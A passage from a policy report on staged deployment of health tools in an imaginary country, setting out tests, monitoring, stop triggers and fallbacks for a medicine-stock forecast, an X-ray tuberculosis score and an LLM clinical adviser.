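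A staged rollout could also answer the question the Penda trial left open, if the ministry chose at random which clinics got the tool first and compared them with the clinics still waiting. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports that Bilal Mateen, who co-wrote the trial's paper and wants to introduce the tool around the world, estimates a study would need about 139,000 people. The imaginary country's clinics see that many patients in less than four days. The expensive part would be finding out what happened to the patients, by phoning them or checking hospital records.

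### Matching three tools to the staff available

The checks in the next table are minimums, and the numbers are starting points that a ministry should adjust.

| | Stock forecast | X-ray score | LLM adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Run it on last year's data and compare it with the old method | Set a threshold for this version using local X-rays with sputum results | Run it silently and review 300 cases in each language and patient group |
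| During use | Count missing reports each month, and phone 20 clinics in each district before a delivery | Chart referrals each month, and test sputum from 300 people the software cleared | Review a random sample each month, compare it with clinics without the tool, and phone some patients |
| Who does it | One analyst and the district officers | The analyst and the laboratory; the tuberculosis programme manager sets the threshold | Senior clinicians independent of the supplier, an analyst and a system administrator |
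| What triggers a stop | More clinics run out of medicine than under the old method for two quarters in a row | The version changes without a test, or three of the 300 cleared people have tuberculosis | The model changes without notice, the logs are missing, reviewers link a death to the advice, or serious errors exceed those at clinics without the tool |
| Fallback | The old spreadsheet | Human readers, or sputum tests for everyone with symptoms | Printed guidelines and a senior clinician to phone |

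Many ministries could start with the stock forecast. An analyst can test it on past data without involving patients, and she can see within a quarter whether clinics ran out. Sierra Leone's system shows that such a tool can do better than a spreadsheet nationwide. But if the forecast is wrong, a child with malaria may die while a clinic waits for more medicine. For the first two quarters, the ministry should therefore hold a reserve that it can send out quickly and have the analyst keep calculating the old forecast for comparison.

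Checking the X-ray score requires a laboratory as well as an analyst. In the earlier example with 1% prevalence, the software clears 6,940 of 10,000 people and misses ten cases. A sample of 300 cleared people would contain 0.4 cases on average. If the software is working as expected, only about one in 100 samples would contain three or more cases, so three is a reasonable trigger for stopping its use. At 5% prevalence, nearly four in ten samples would contain three or more cases even if the software performed the same, so the programme would need a higher trigger. A ministry with one good laboratory can start in the province that the laboratory serves and add the others later.

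An LLM adviser is the hardest of the three to check because its advice covers almost every disease and reviewers need clinical training to judge it. Ten clinics are enough for a first stage. They would have 100,000 visits a year, and one reviewer could check 1% of them in about 83 hours. Rwanda plans to start in more than 50 clinics. At the same number of visits per clinic, 50 clinics would have 500,000 visits a year, and checking 1% of them would take about 420 hours.

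A ministry could use the stock forecast nationwide, the X-ray score in one province and the LLM in ten clinics, all in the same year. This would address the Tony Blair Institute's objection that governments which begin with low-risk tools get only small benefits and put off the tools that could help most. If the ministry can't find clinicians to review the LLM's advice, it can still use the LLM to draft letters and summarise guidelines for staff who check the text before using it. It should not use the LLM for advice on individual patients until it has at least one reviewer and someone with the authority to switch the LLM off.
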